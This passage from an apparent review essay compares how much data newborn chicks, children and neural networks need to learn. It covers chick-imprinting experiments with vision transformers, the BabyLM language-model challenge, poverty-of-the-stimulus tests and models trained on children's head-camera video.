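Here s is the similarity between the image's list and another image's, from −1 to 1, and s₁ and s₂ are the values for the next two images. Suppose the batch also contains 100 images from other moments. If every similarity is 0, the fraction is 2/102 and the loss is 3.9. If the next two images have a similarity of 1 and the rest stay at 0, the loss falls to 2.0. Giving every image the same list would bring the fraction back to 2/102, so the network has to find features that change slowly, such as the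 object's shape, which stays the same when the simulated chick turns its head even though nearly every pixel changes.

Pandey and colleagues then froze each network and trained a simple classifier on its outputs to tell the two objects apart. They trained the classifier on labelled images from eleven of the twelve ranges of angle and tested it on the twelfth. The networks did as well as the chicks or better, though the smallest did worse than the others. The networks still matched the chicks when the classifier had labels for only one range. Convolutional networks trained in the same way beat the transformers by 7.3 percent. Pandey and colleagues conclude that vision transformers "were not more data hungry than newborn visual systems".

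### How even the comparison was

Pandey and colleagues matched the network's surroundings to the chicks' but did not match the number of images. They estimate that a visual system learns from about one image every tenth of a second. At that rate, a chick that sleeps half the time would see 430,000 images on its first day and 3 million in its first week. The network's 80,000 images correspond to just over two hours awake, but it went through them 100 times. That is 8 million presentations, over two and a half times the chick's total for the week. The network therefore needed less variety than the chick received, and possibly more repetition. Nobody knows how much of the week the chicks needed, because the tests began only in the second week.

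The network's test was also easier. Its classifier learned from labelled pictures of both objects, whereas the chicks had no labels and first saw the unfamiliar object during the tests. In a version without labels, Pandey and colleagues trained an extra part of the network to redraw the images of its own object. They counted an answer as correct if the network redrew its own object more accurately than the unfamiliar one. It was right 62.1 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

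Some networks can do well on the version with labels before learning anything from the box. *Parallel development of object recognition in newborn chicks and deep neural networks* (Pandey, Lee and colleagues, 2024) compared trained and untrained convolutional networks.

| Layers | Correct before training | Correct after training |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 52.5% | 77.2% |
| 10 | 60.1% | 88.9% |
| 34 | 76.1% | 80.3% |

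(The 4-layer network learned from time, and the other two from artificially altered copies of each image.)

The first column shows how much each network's design contributed, and the difference between the two columns shows how much the network learned. No one can fill in the first column for chicks, because a chick can't recognise an object it has never seen. The networks' success shows that the images in the box contain enough information for a learner that knows nothing about objects, but it doesn't show that chicks start out that way.

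In 2013, Wood concluded that the machinery for recognising objects from any angle was inherent in the newborn brain. The 2024 paper, which he co-wrote, withdraws this and claims only that chicks are born with a general-purpose system that learns from time. In support of this view, networks that learned from time did poorly on the same angles as the chicks, and agreed with the average chick about as well as individual chicks did. The view is also supported by evidence that chicks need the right experience. *The Development of Object Recognition Requires Experience with the Surface Features* reports that chicks raised with a line drawing of an object still performed at chance after over 100 hours with it. Chicks also fail to learn to recognise objects from new angles if the objects move too fast or too jerkily.

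In *Computational origins of shape perception*, Pandey, Wood and Wood (2025) tested how networks group objects they have never seen. Untrained transformers grouped them by colour. After training on 80,000 views of a single object, they grouped them by shape, as chicks do, but only if the simulated chick could move and look around freely. The training also changed the colours of 80 percent of the images at random, which teaches a network to ignore colour. Real chicks don't see such altered images, but Pandey and colleagues argue that the eye's uneven mix of light-sensitive cells could have a similar effect.

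### Networks that have to act

A chick also has to walk to the right screen. Pak and colleagues put 312 small networks into simulated bodies that could move around the virtual box, and trained them by reinforcement learning with rewards for seeing something new. All the chicks imprinted, but only 37 percent of the networks did, and 5 percent of the networks recognised the object from new angles. A reward for novelty may have been a poor choice, since imprinting is an attraction to something familiar.

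In *A Newborn Embodied Turing Test for Comparing Object Segmentation*, Garimella, Pak and colleagues (2024) used a better reward, which grew with the object's size in the agent's field of view. Both chicks and agents were raised with one object in front of one background, and then had to recognise it in front of others. All the chicks could do this, but none of the agents could, even with larger networks, a motion-sensitive eye or ten times as much training. Ready-made vision networks such as Segment Anything, which its developers had trained on millions of images to pick out objects, didn't help either.

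Garimella and colleagues found that parts of these ready-made networks separated the object from the background, but the agents didn't learn to rely on those parts. The reward did little to encourage this, because walking towards the screen made the object and the background larger together. Chicks may rely on motion to tell the two apart, since the object turned while the background stood still.

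The agents' failure can't be due to a shortage of images, because the ready-made networks had seen far more than any chick. Either the chicks learn in a better way or they start with a bias towards moving things, and the experiment doesn't show which. Zador and colleagues attribute AI's inefficiency with data to a flaw in its architecture that larger models are unlikely to fix, and these results fit that view better than the earlier ones do. Samantha Wood (2026), who worked on all these studies, now stresses how evolution shaped the body. She argues that perception and thought can emerge from a general-purpose network if it is in a body suited to its surroundings.

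### Hidden objects, faces and first steps

Chicks expect an object to keep existing when they can't see it. In *Object permanence in newborn chicks is robust against opposing evidence* (2024), Wood, Ullman and colleagues raised eight chicks with one virtual object and nothing it could disappear behind. When the object later moved behind one of two screens, all eight chicks spent more of the next minute beside that screen. In a harder version, a screen slid in front of the object and carried it to one side, and seven of the eight went to the right place.

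Four chicks were then raised in a world where an object that went behind one screen always came out from behind the other. After thousands of such events, they still went to the screen where the object had disappeared, as did four chicks raised with normal events. A learner guided only by its data would have picked up the switch, because it happened every time. The groups were very small, and a chick that simply goes to where it last saw the object would do the same, but thousands of examples still failed to change what the chicks did. The expectation does depend on some experience, since chicks raised with an object that visibly jumps about are worse at finding hidden objects.

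Human newborns prefer patterns that look like faces. In 1975 Goren, Sarty and Wu moved head-shaped boards in front of 40 babies, typically nine minutes old. The babies turned further to follow a face than a board with scrambled features. Later studies found that newborns also prefer patterns with more elements in the top half, even if the patterns look nothing like a face. Babies may therefore inherit only a very crude preference, but it would still point their eyes at faces while the rest of the brain learns to tell people apart.

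Experiments with monkeys have given conflicting results on how long a preference for faces lasts without practice. Sugita (2008) raised monkeys for at least six months without letting them see a face, and the monkeys still preferred pictures of faces to pictures of objects. Arcaro and colleagues (2017) raised monkeys whose carers wore masks. Those monkeys looked more at hands than at faces, and their brains didn't develop the usual areas for recognising faces.

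Some animals, like Karpathy's zebras, can run soon after birth, though a foal usually needs closer to an hour than a few minutes. Karpathy also told Patel that much of what looks like learning in animals is the brain maturing. Leonard Carmichael showed in 1926 that the two are easy to confuse. He kept salamander embryos under an anaesthetic that let them grow but not move, until untreated ones had been swimming for five days. Within half an hour of waking, the anaesthetised animals swam almost as well as the untreated ones.

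Human babies take about a year to walk, while zebras walk soon after birth, but this difference may reflect when they mature more than how much they learn. Garwicz, Christensson and Psouni (2009) compared 24 species of mammal and found that adult brain mass accounted for 94 percent of the variation in the time from conception to walking. A zebra spends about a year in the womb, so it does much of its maturing before birth. Children also practise, and Karen Adolph and colleagues found in 2012 that toddlers take about 2,400 steps and fall 17 times in an hour of play. If some of their progress would have come without practice, counting those steps overstates how much data walking requires.

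### Training before birth

An ability that is present at birth may still be a product of learning. Before an animal's eyes open, waves of activity spread across its retina. Each wave is a connected patch that moves along a continuous path, much as an object does. Wood and colleagues cite simulations in which such waves prepare a network for vision when a learning rule strengthens connections between cells that fire in close succession. The 2024 paper on chicks and networks speculates that the waves could turn general-purpose wiring into something like a convolutional network.

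Ge and colleagues (2021) found that in mice, the waves of activity in the retina just before the eyes open tend to flow in the same direction as the scene will when the animal runs forward. When they disrupted this pattern, cells in a visual area of the brain became worse at distinguishing directions of motion.

The waves are training data, but they come from the animal's own body and contain no information about the outside world. They therefore count as part of what a newborn inherits. A genome needs far less space to specify the waves and the learning rule than to specify the finished wiring.

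Sounds from outside reach the womb. DeCasper and Spence (1986) asked pregnant women to read a story aloud, such as *The Cat in the Hat*, twice a day for the last six weeks of pregnancy. After birth, the babies changed the rhythm of their sucking to hear that story instead of a new one, a preference they must have learned rather than inherited.

### From chicks to language and mathematics

The sensory circuits of birds and mammals have similar cells and connections in different arrangements, so the chick experiments are probably relevant to human vision. They provide little evidence about language because chicks don't learn grammar, and no one would strictly limit the sentences a child hears to run a similar experiment.

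Chicks have a rough sense of number. Rugani and colleagues (2009) let chicks imprint on five identical objects, then hid some behind one screen and the rest behind another. Even after a few objects had moved from one screen to the other in full view, the chicks usually went to the screen that hid more. Exact numbers seem to require more than this rough sense, since a group of deaf Nicaraguans without a conventional language had not mastered them.

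None of this refutes Sutskever's case for a better learning method, which is based on skills humans developed recently, such as mathematics and programming. A rough sense of number might help a child start counting, but the child would still have to learn much more to do algebra.

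## Language models trained on a child's share of words

Researchers can control the text a network reads as strictly as they control the images a chick sees. They train a language model from random weights on no more words than a child encounters, then test how well it handles grammar and meaning. If the model does worse than people, the difference must come from the prior, the learning method, the missing senses or the tests, rather than the number of words.

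### The BabyLM challenge

BabyLM, a yearly competition that began in 2023, has become the standard version of this experiment. Teams train a model on at most 10 million or 100 million words. In *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge*, Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues (2025) equate the smaller limit with a child's first two to five years of language. The larger limit is a rounded-up estimate of the number of words a child hears by age twelve.

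The organisers supply training text, though teams may substitute other text within the budget. In 2023 only 5 percent of the supplied text was speech to children, and the largest part was film subtitles. The 2026 collection has 28 million words from CHILDES, an archive of transcribed conversations with children, and the rest is mostly children's stories, subtitles, adult dialogue and an encyclopedia in simple English (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026, *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual*). Many of the words in CHILDES come from the children themselves (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026, *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax*).

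The main grammar test, BLiMP, has 67 sets of 1,000 sentence pairs. One sentence in each pair is grammatical and the other contains a small error, as in "The dogs near the gate bark" and "The dogs near the gate barks". A model gets a pair right if it assigns the grammatical sentence a higher probability. Random guessing would score 50 percent.

To test how well models handle meaning, the organisers use GLUE, a set of tasks such as deciding whether one sentence follows from another. Their baseline models scored no better than chance on it without further training, so teams first fine-tune their models on labelled examples of each task.

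The rules on repetition have changed. In 2023 teams could go through their text as often as they liked, on the grounds that people also replay memories. The winner made over 450 passes with the larger budget and over 2,000 with the smaller, or about 45 billion and 20 billion words in total. *Findings of the Second BabyLM Challenge* (2024) reports that models with more computation scored higher. Since 2025 the organisers have ranked only models that go through their text about ten times. Choshen and colleagues consider hundreds of repetitions implausible for a child, and they also want to give groups without many computers a chance. The winner of a separate contest, *The First ChineseBabyLM Challenge* (2026), made 60 passes.

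### Winning models and their scores

Most winners are trained to predict hidden words in a passage from the words on both sides, whereas a GPT-style model predicts each word only from the words before it. ELC-BERT, the 2023 winner, is trained to fill gaps in this way, and each of its layers takes input from all the earlier layers instead of just the one before it. GPT-BERT, the 2024 winner, is trained on both kinds of prediction at once.

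| Learner | Words in training text | Correct on BLiMP |
|---|---|---|
| Best baseline, 2023 | 10 million | 63% |
| ELC-BERT | 10 million | 80% |
| GPT-BERT | 10 million | 81% |
| Best baseline, 2023 | 100 million | 75% |
| ELC-BERT | 100 million | 85% |
| GPT-BERT | 100 million | 86% |
| RoBERTa (2019) | about 30 billion | 87% |
| Llama 2 (2023) | about 1.5 trillion | 84% |
| An individual adult | | 89% |

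ELC-BERT trained on 10 million words did better than the best baseline trained on 100 million, so changing the method helped more than using ten times the data. Some of the gain came from the extra passes over the training text. When trained on 100 million words, ELC-BERT also slightly outperformed Llama 2, which had about 15,000 times as many. Llama 2 still did better on GLUE, scoring 84 percent against 78, even though it only had examples in its input while the small models were fine-tuned.

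BLiMP evidently can't measure most of what models learn from the extra trillion words. It also leaves little room for higher scores, since one person agrees with the official answer 89 percent of the time. When several people vote on each pair, the majority is right 96 percent of the time.

Warstadt and colleagues thought in 2023 that models would probably match people on these tests within a few years. In Bazin and colleagues' comparison of the winners up to 2025, GPT-BERT still has the highest BLiMP score, so the record has hardly changed, though the limit on passes through the training data has also made the contest harder. The fourth round adds a track for English, Dutch and Chinese together and ends with a workshop in Budapest in late October 2026.

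The organisers also tested whether models follow grammatical or superficial rules. They fine-tuned each model to classify sentences on which two rules gave the same answer, such as "contains the word *the*" and "contains an adjective", then tested it on sentences where the rules disagreed. On a scale from −1 (always the superficial rule) to 1 (always the grammatical one), ELC-BERT scored 0.47 after training on 100 million words, and Llama 2 scored 0.26. Earlier work had found that models of RoBERTa's type needed over a billion words to score above zero, so here too a better design made up for a good deal of data.

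These models do much worse on tests of general knowledge. In one of them, EWoK, a model must choose the more plausible of two statements in a given situation, and the models in *Findings of the Second BabyLM Challenge* did little better than guessing.

### Putting the easy sentences first

Because parents speak more simply to younger children, many teams have tried training a model on easy sentences first, an approach called curriculum learning. In 2023, 13 of the 31 teams did so. They sorted text by sentence length, word frequency, grammatical complexity or how poorly another model predicted each sentence. Most saw no consistent improvement. One team tested a range of such schemes with careful controls, and none helped on all tasks.

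Later rounds have had the same result whenever people decided the order, but methods that adapt to the model's progress work better. *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* (2026) describes the winner of the 2025 contest at 10 million words. As training goes on, the words that this model already predicts easily are hidden less often. Bazin and colleagues count this as a kind of curriculum, though it is nothing like what a parent does.

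Repetition may be one reason a fixed order matters so little, because the model has seen all the hard sentences by the start of the second pass. Order did matter for the people in the experiment with rings of pictures and digits.

### Rules that children rarely hear

BLiMP mostly covers common grammar, but linguists have argued for decades about constructions that are very rare. A child who hears "The dog is hungry" and "Is the dog hungry?" could conclude that moving the first "is" to the front makes a question. For "The dog that is barking is hungry", that rule wrongly gives "Is the dog that barking is hungry?". The correct rule is to move the "is" of the main clause. In his argument from the poverty of the stimulus, Noam Chomsky claimed that children hear too little to single out such rules, so they must be born with constraints on what a grammar can look like.

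Yang, Bisazza and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument*, tested it on four constructions:

- Questions such as the one about the barking dog.
- "Islands", parts of a sentence that a question word can't come from. "Who did she thank after meeting Tom?" is fine, but "Who did she thank Tom after meeting?" is not.
- Binding. In "The king said the queen blamed herself", the last word has to refer to the queen, so "himself" would be wrong.
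- "Wanna". "When do you wanna laugh?" works, but "Who do you want to laugh?" can't become "Who do you wanna laugh?".

They assembled texts of 10, 30 and 50 million words, about three quarters of them transcribed speech and subtitles, and removed every sentence they counted as direct evidence for the right rule. They trained small GPT-2 models from scratch on these texts and tested them on sentence pairs, as in BLiMP. In the 100-million-word text, they left the direct evidence in. They also tested the original GPT-2, which OpenAI trained on 40 gigabytes of web pages, or roughly 7 billion words.

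| Construction | 10 million words, no direct examples | 100 million words | GPT-2, about 7 billion words | Children, in earlier studies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | 56% | 52% | 79% | 38% at about four, 80% at about five |
| Islands | 68% | 82% | 95% | 55–67% at about three, 78–93% at four or five |
| Binding | 53% | 73% | 78% | 58% at four, 89% at six |
| "Wanna" | 78% | 92% | 44% | Like adults by about four |

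Models trained on 10 million words with no direct examples of the four constructions still beat chance on all of them, so they must have learned something from related sentences. When Yang and colleagues restored the direct examples at their natural rate, the scores didn't consistently improve. Direct evidence about questions made up only 0.22 percent of the sentences in their text, but at ten words a sentence, that is still about 2,200 examples in 10 million words.

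However, a program can beat chance on some of these tests without representing clauses. Yang and colleagues also tested one that only counts sequences of up to five words. With 10 million words, it got 77 percent on "wanna", about the same as the transformer, and 61 percent on questions, better than the transformer. Scores on these two constructions may therefore reflect which words tend to occur together. GPT-2's poor result on "wanna" probably has a similar cause, since web pages rarely use the word. The counting program did worse than the transformer on islands and worse than chance on binding, so the transformer's scores on those two are better evidence that a network can learn structure from the number of words a child hears.

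The comparison with children is also clearest for binding. The transformer's score rose from 53 percent to 58, 65 and 73 as the text grew from 10 million words to 100 million, while another type of network reached 76. The transformer was still improving at 100 million words, although Yang and colleagues describe the results as a plateau near 75 percent. GPT-2's score of 78 percent suggests that the transformer would have levelled off soon afterwards. Children improve from 58 percent to 89 between the ages of four and six. At the Denver rate, they have heard fewer than 30 million words by then.

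More text didn't help the models at all on questions. They stayed near chance, whereas five-year-olds get four out of five right. The percentages aren't strictly comparable, but if anything the models had the easier task, because they only had to prefer one sentence to another, while the children had to produce sentences or act them out with toys. GPT-5.4 got over 90 percent on every part of the test, so a network with enough text and weights can learn the rules.

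Bazin and colleagues conclude that these models have neither vindicated Chomsky's argument nor, as some psycholinguists claim, refuted it. That seems right. A network without any built-in grammar learns some grammar from a child's share of words, which counts against the strongest version of the argument. Children could learn the rest with the help of many kinds of prior besides an inborn grammar.

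### Frank's explanations for the gap

In *Bridging the data gap between children and large language models* (2023), the psychologist Michael Frank estimated that large language models receive 10,000 to 100,000 times as much language data as children do. He suggested three reasons why children might need so much less: they already have concepts to attach words to, they can connect language with what they see and touch, and they learn by interacting with people who respond to them.

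Another possibility is that children get better data. Frank, Steven Feng and Noah Goodman tested this in 2024 by training models on 29 million words of speech to children and comparing them with models trained on other text. The models trained on the speech did no better, and ordering the speech by the children's ages made no difference. The researchers took this as support for the view that children have a much more efficient learning algorithm. The result suggests that the advantage lies in the learner rather than the data, but it doesn't show whether children have a better learning method or start with a better prior.

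Results from training models on speech to children are mixed. After controlling for other factors, Yang and colleagues found that their models learned questions, binding and "wanna" better from child-oriented text than from Wikipedia. Another team, cited in Bazin and colleagues' review, found no difference on the grammar benchmark BLiMP.

Yang and colleagues also tested three models, each with a different built-in prior. They first trained one on nested brackets, to prepare it for clauses inside clauses. The second used the grammatical structure of each sentence to steer its attention. The third began with a strong preference for nearby words, to imitate a small child's short memory, and gradually lost it. The second model was consistently the best on broad grammar tests. On the four rare constructions, the gains were smaller and less consistent, and what helped with binding didn't help with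 islands.

These are priors about sentence structure, whereas Frank's first suggestion was about concepts, such as what people want and how objects behave. No BabyLM model starts training with anything like those concepts. In a 2025 study, Tom McCoy and Tom Griffiths used an outer loop to give a network a prior taken from a Bayesian model. The network could then learn simple artificial languages from limited data and still learn some English grammar from ordinary sentences.

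Attempts to add images or interaction to the training have gone badly so far. Choshen and colleagues report that no entry trained on images and text beat the organisers' baselines, and that no entry trained by interacting with another model beat the best text-only entries. The organisers have now dropped both as separate tracks. *Dialogue Is Not Enough to Make a Communicative BabyLM* (2025) describes a model trained on conversations and then rewarded for good replies. Its best version scored 56 percent on BLiMP, compared with 72 percent for the baseline.

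None of this rules out Frank's explanations. A captioned photograph is a poor substitute for a father holding out a spoon and saying "hot", and current networks may be bad at using even the information the photograph and caption contain. But blind children's success with language suggests that sight can't be the main reason children need fewer words than networks.

### What equal word counts leave unequal

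A model that makes ten passes through 100 million words processes a billion words, while a child hears each sentence once. Bazin and colleagues regard this as a serious and neglected flaw. Repetition adds no new information, though, and it looks excessive only if one counts exposures and ignores computation. A network with 100 million weights that processes 45 billion words performs about 4 × 10^19 operations, and Cotra's estimate for a human brain up to age thirty is about 25,000 times higher. The number of passes still matters when comparing methods, because a learner that needs to see a sentence ten times learns less from each exposure.

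A transcript makes words easier for the model to identify because they are already separated and always spelled the same way, whereas a baby has to find them in a continuous stream of sound. But a transcript leaves out tone of voice, gestures and whatever the speaker was pointing at, which must make the meaning harder to work out.

Some of the training text may not belong in a child's share of words. A third of GPT-BERT's training mix came from Cosmopedia, a collection generated by a large language model, and Yang and colleagues used AI-generated children's stories. Such text can be unusually clear and well organised because the model that generated it was trained on far more than 100 million words. The word count stays within the limit, but another network has already done part of the work of turning trillions of words into good examples.

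The tests are also narrow, because the models only choose between two sentences, while people can say whether a single sentence sounds right. Shah, Warstadt and colleagues, including Frank, warn in *On the use of foundation models in cognitive science* (2026) that matching people's scores doesn't show that a model works the way people do. The five-word counting program is a good example. In 2023 one team also found that models with better scores were no better at predicting psycholinguistic data from people. Wilcox and the other organisers (2025) accept that BabyLMs have learned robust generalisations from a human-scale dataset, but not yet in a way that is plausible for a human mind.

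People may be at a disadvantage on the task that models train on, which is predicting the next token. Buck Shlegeris and colleagues found in 2022 that people were worse at it than even relatively small versions of GPT-3. Models learn grammar only as a by-product of this task, and they must also use their weights to predict surnames, dates and turns of phrase, which a child can ignore. But the GPT-3 models had read hundreds of billions of tokens, so the result doesn't show that a network trained on as many words as a child hears would beat people at prediction.

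### How much of the gap is left

Little of the gap remains on everyday grammar, where the best models trained on 100 million words come within about three points of an individual adult on BLiMP. Results from GPT-2 give a rough idea of how much more data models need for rarer constructions. It matches five-year-olds on questions after about 7 billion words, 300 times the 23 million or so that a child has heard by that age. On binding, it is still about 11 points behind six-year-olds after 250 times as many words. These factors rest on different tests for children and models, and GPT-2 is a 2019 design trained on web pages for adults, so a better model might lower them. Even so, they are far smaller than the hundred-thousand-fold difference in raw word counts.

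Nobody has a comparable figure for conversation, reasoning or knowledge of the world. A five-year-old can learn the rules of a new game from a short explanation, but Choshen and colleagues say that getting a model of this size to learn from examples in its input at all is still an open problem.

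## Vision models trained on what children see

BabyLM models learn words from text alone, but children usually hear words while looking at something. Researchers have therefore also trained networks on video from small cameras that children wear on their heads. *Self-supervised learning through the eyes of a child* (Orhan, Gupta and Lake, 2020) describes an early attempt, and newer models learn from much more footage.

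### What head cameras record

The two main collections are SAYCam and BabyView. For SAYCam, three families recorded an hour or two a week from when their child was about six months old until the age of two or two and a half, for a total of about 470 hours. According to *BabyVLM-V2* (2025), most of the speech consists of simple instructions and descriptions from caregivers. *EgoBabyVLM* (Lin, Rust and colleagues, 2026) reports that BabyView comes from 31 children aged 6 to 30 months and that its 2025 version has 863 hours.

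The cameras capture only a small part of a child's life. The longest SAYCam record has 194 hours of video from two years. At twelve waking hours a day, that is about 2 percent of what the child saw. BabyView averages 28 hours per child.

The recordings show that infants spend most of their time in a few rooms, and that most of the faces they see belong to the few people who look after them. They also tend to see the same few objects of each kind. The psychologist Carolyn Mervis kept a diary of her one-year-old son's experiences and found that nearly all his "ducks" were a toy mallard, a soap dish and a Donald Duck sweet dispenser. Ramirez, Clerkin and colleagues (2025), in *A solution to generalized learning from small training sets*, checked this pattern for eight kinds of object, such as cups, spoons and chairs, using head-camera images from 87 mealtimes of 14 infants. On average, the most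 frequently seen object made up 48 percent of an infant's views of its kind, and the top three made up 78 percent.

Infants between 6 and 12 months old can recognise new examples of some familiar kinds of object. Ramirez and colleagues suggest that seeing the same cup repeatedly helps, because the cup looks different when it is upside down, half hidden or in the dishwasher. Some of these views look very similar and others hardly alike, with intermediate views linking them. In the researchers' computer experiments, small training sets with this structure helped networks recognise new objects.

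### Learning to see from 200 hours

Orhan and Lake (2023), in *Learning high-level visual representations from a child's perspective without strong inductive biases*, trained vision transformers from scratch on unlabelled frames from the 194 hours of video from one SAYCam child. Each network received two altered versions of each frame, such as different crops, and was trained to produce matching outputs for both. They then froze the networks and tested their outputs on nine tasks, including naming objects and places and outlining objects. For most of these tasks, they trained a simple classifier on labelled examples.

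They trained the same kind of network on other material for comparison, including ImageNet, a collection of 1.28 million photographs (here without the labels).

| Training material | Average score, relative to all of ImageNet |
|---|---|
| All of ImageNet | 100% |
| 200 hours of short YouTube clips | 75% |
| 194 hours from one child | 70% |
| A tenth of ImageNet | 70% |
| 200 hours from adults' head cameras | 66% |
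| None (random weights) | 19% |

At five frames a second, the child's video contains 3.5 million images, but training on them helped the network only about as much as training on 128,000 photographs. Neighbouring frames are nearly identical, while the photographs show a much wider variety of things. The network was also worse at separating objects from their backgrounds than the one trained on ImageNet. A second type of network, which filled in the missing half of a picture, got colours and rough outlines right but had trouble with details such as a dog's legs.

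The child's footage was about as useful as the adults', and networks trained on the other two children's footage scored 65 and 67 percent. If children's experience were especially good training data for a network, their footage should have beaten the adults' more clearly. Orhan and Lake caution that such broad tests could miss finer differences.

### Extrapolating to human-level recognition

Emin Orhan has twice tried to estimate how much video a network would need to recognise objects as well as a person. His human benchmark comes from an experiment in which two people could consult 13 labelled photographs for each of ImageNet's 1,000 categories. They had five guesses at the category of each new photograph. One person's guesses included the right category 88 percent of the time, and the other's 95 percent. Orhan took 90 percent as the human level.

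Orhan (2021), in *How much human-like visual experience do current self-supervised learning algorithms need*, trained networks on up to 1,301 hours of video, fine-tuned them on 13 labelled photographs per category, and extrapolated to estimate how much video they would need to reach 90 percent accuracy. The estimate was about 0.9 million years for one training method and 1.4 billion years for the other. With twice as many labelled photographs, both estimates fell more than a hundredfold, to 6,400 years and 2.3 million years. It isn't clear how many labelled photographs would make the test fair, because the two people had been hearing the names of many of these things all their lives.

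The 2021 estimates assumed that only the amount of video would grow. In *Scaling may be all you need for achieving human-level object recognition capacity* (Orhan, 2023), the networks and images grow too. Orhan trained six designs on different amounts of video, up to 4,971 hours, and fitted this formula to the results:

accuracy = (a₁ log n + b₁) × (a₂ log d + b₂) × (a₃ log r + b₃)

Here n is the amount of video, d is the number of weights, r is the number of pixels in each image, and the a's and b's are fitted numbers. Because the bracketed terms are multiplied together, doubling the video helps more when the network is larger and the images are sharper. A small network with coarse images would still need at least a million years of video.

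Orhan's best network got 71 percent with the larger set of labelled photographs. The formula predicts 94 percent if all three quantities are quadrupled, to 20,000 hours of video, 2.5 billion weights and images of about 950 by 950 pixels. A child who is awake for twelve hours a day has seen 20,000 hours by the age of four and a half. The prediction for this larger network drops to 84 percent if it gets 13 photographs per category, as the people did.

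This is a projection, since Orhan didn't train a network of that size. The predicted score rises by about ten points each time all three quantities double, so one more doubling would take it past 100 percent. The formula therefore can't hold far above the human level, though Orhan got broadly similar results with two other formulas. Only a tenth of the video came from children, and three quarters came from adults' head cameras.

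The drop from a million years to a few shows how much an estimate of sample efficiency can depend on a network's size. The brain still has far more connections than the network in the projection.

For distorted photographs, the projection is less favourable to networks. Again with the larger set of labels, a network would need 14 years of continuous video, or more than 20 years of waking life, to come close to human accuracy, whereas children do so much sooner.

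### Children and distorted pictures

Huber, Geirhos and Wichmann (2022), in *The developmental trajectory of object recognition robustness*, tested 146 children aged 4 to 15 and nine adults. Each picture appeared for 0.3 seconds, and the participant then pointed to one of 16 icons, such as a cat, a clock or an aeroplane. One test replaced up to 35 percent of the pixels with black or white ones, and another warped the pictures. Only 26 children under seven took these two tests.

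The four- to six-year-olds did better on the distorted pictures than two networks trained on ImageNet's 1.28 million photographs. Networks trained on 14 million to 3.6 billion images matched and sometimes beat the human scores.

To compare the amounts of data, Huber and colleagues estimated how many images a child has seen. A five-year-old has been awake for about 99 million seconds and has moved their eyes to a new spot about 2.56 times a second, which makes 254 million glances. Many of these land on much the same scene, so Huber and colleagues divided the total by 24 for a low estimate of 10.6 million images and by 3 for a high estimate of 84.8 million.

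The children had therefore seen at least eight times as many different images as the networks they beat. A fairer comparison is with BiT-M, a network that learned from 14 million images and was about as robust as a child of six or seven. On the low estimate, a child of that age has also seen about 14 million images. But BiT-M went through its images 30 times, so it needed about as much data as the child, or about 30 times as much if repeats count. It also had labels for all its images, while nobody names most of what a child looks at.

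The effect of age is better evidence that children and networks learn differently. Noise reduced the youngest children's accuracy by about the same proportion as the adults', although the adults had seen roughly eight times as many images. The young children mostly made errors on a few categories, such as clocks, that they found hard even without noise. If human robustness came mainly from the amount of practice, it should have kept improving after the age of five.

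Children also rely more on shape than these networks do. When a picture combined the shape of a cat with the texture of elephant skin, the youngest children went by shape in 88 percent of the cases where they chose either animal. BiT-M did so in 57 percent, and the ImageNet networks in 8 and 26 percent. The difference may not be permanent, since a 2023 Google network with 22 billion weights reached 87 percent, but it trained on about 4 billion images, far more than the children had seen.

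### Matching words to pictures

Wai Keen Vong, Wentao Wang, Orhan and Lake tested whether a network can also learn what words mean from a child's video. For their 2024 paper in *Science*, they used 61 hours of video from one SAYCam child, with about 37,500 transcribed utterances. One part of the network turned each utterance into a list of numbers, and another part did the same for a video frame from around the same moment. Training made the lists similar for matching pairs and different for mismatched ones, much as the networks in the chick experiments learned to match images close together in time.

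Suppose a parent says "ball" ten times. A ball is in view six of those times, but in only 5 percent of the frames that go with other speech. A table is in view seven of those times, but also in 70 percent of the other frames. Detecting a ball therefore helps the network find the right frame much more than detecting a table does, so it learns to connect the word with the ball.

The network was tested on 22 words without further training on them. Given a word, it picked the right frame out of four 62 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for guessing. CLIP, a network trained on 400 million captioned images from the web, got 67 percent. Words for things that always look much the same were easier than words like "toy". The child-trained network's accuracy fell to about 35 percent when the pictures came from outside the child's surroundings and showed objects on a white background.

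Later work has removed some doubts about this result. Vong and Lake (2025), in *On the robustness of modeling grounded word learning*, used automatic transcription to get seven times as much data and extended the approach to all three SAYCam children. *Continual Visual and Verbal Learning Through a Child's Egocentric Input* (2026) reports that a network can learn such words in a single pass through the video, in the order the child saw it. The repeated passes that people often object to in BabyLM are therefore not essential here.

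The pairing of words and frames is still crude, because a parent may name a ball a few seconds before the child looks at it. *Objects Before Words* (2026) describes a network that follows objects through several neighbouring frames and matches the speech to them. It did better on the child's own video, but only modestly better on other pictures.

### Near chance after 863 hours

Lin and colleagues set up the EgoBabyVLM challenge to find out whether anyone can build a network that learns language from BabyView's 863 hours and nothing else. They first tested two standard designs, one that learns to match pictures with text, as CLIP does, and one that learns to write captions. The test has about 3,700 questions on nouns, adjectives and simple grammar, all using words from the network's training data. Guessing would score 50 percent.

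They also trained both designs on similar amounts of other material, and measured how well the words in each collection fit the pictures on a scale from 0 to 1. A score of 0 means real pairs fit no better than random ones, and 1 means the two can be told apart completely.

| Training material | Fit between words and pictures | Matching design | Caption design |
|---|---|---|---|
| BabyView | 0.01 | 54% | 51% |
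| Adults' head cameras | 0.02 | 51% | 49% |
| Instructional videos | 0.19 | 56% | 52% |
| Captioned photographs | 0.92 | 67% | 62% |

CLIP scored 79 percent on the same test. Lin and colleagues conclude that current designs depend on captions that describe the picture, whereas infants learn from speech that seldom describes what they see. Their finding that scores fell as they mismatched more photographs and captions supports this. But the matching design still got 61 percent when they shuffled three quarters of the captions. A network can evidently learn despite many bad pairs if the rest are good, so BabyView must contain very few good pairs or be difficult in other ways. Learning from pictures didn't improve the networks' language either, and both BabyView models did slightly worse afterwards on tests with text alone.

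Differences between the tests probably explain much of the gap between these scores and Vong and colleagues' success with only 61 hours of footage. Their main test used frames from the same child's home, so the network could recognise the same crib and ball it had trained on. It did much worse on other pictures. BabyView also mixes footage from 31 homes, with far less from each.

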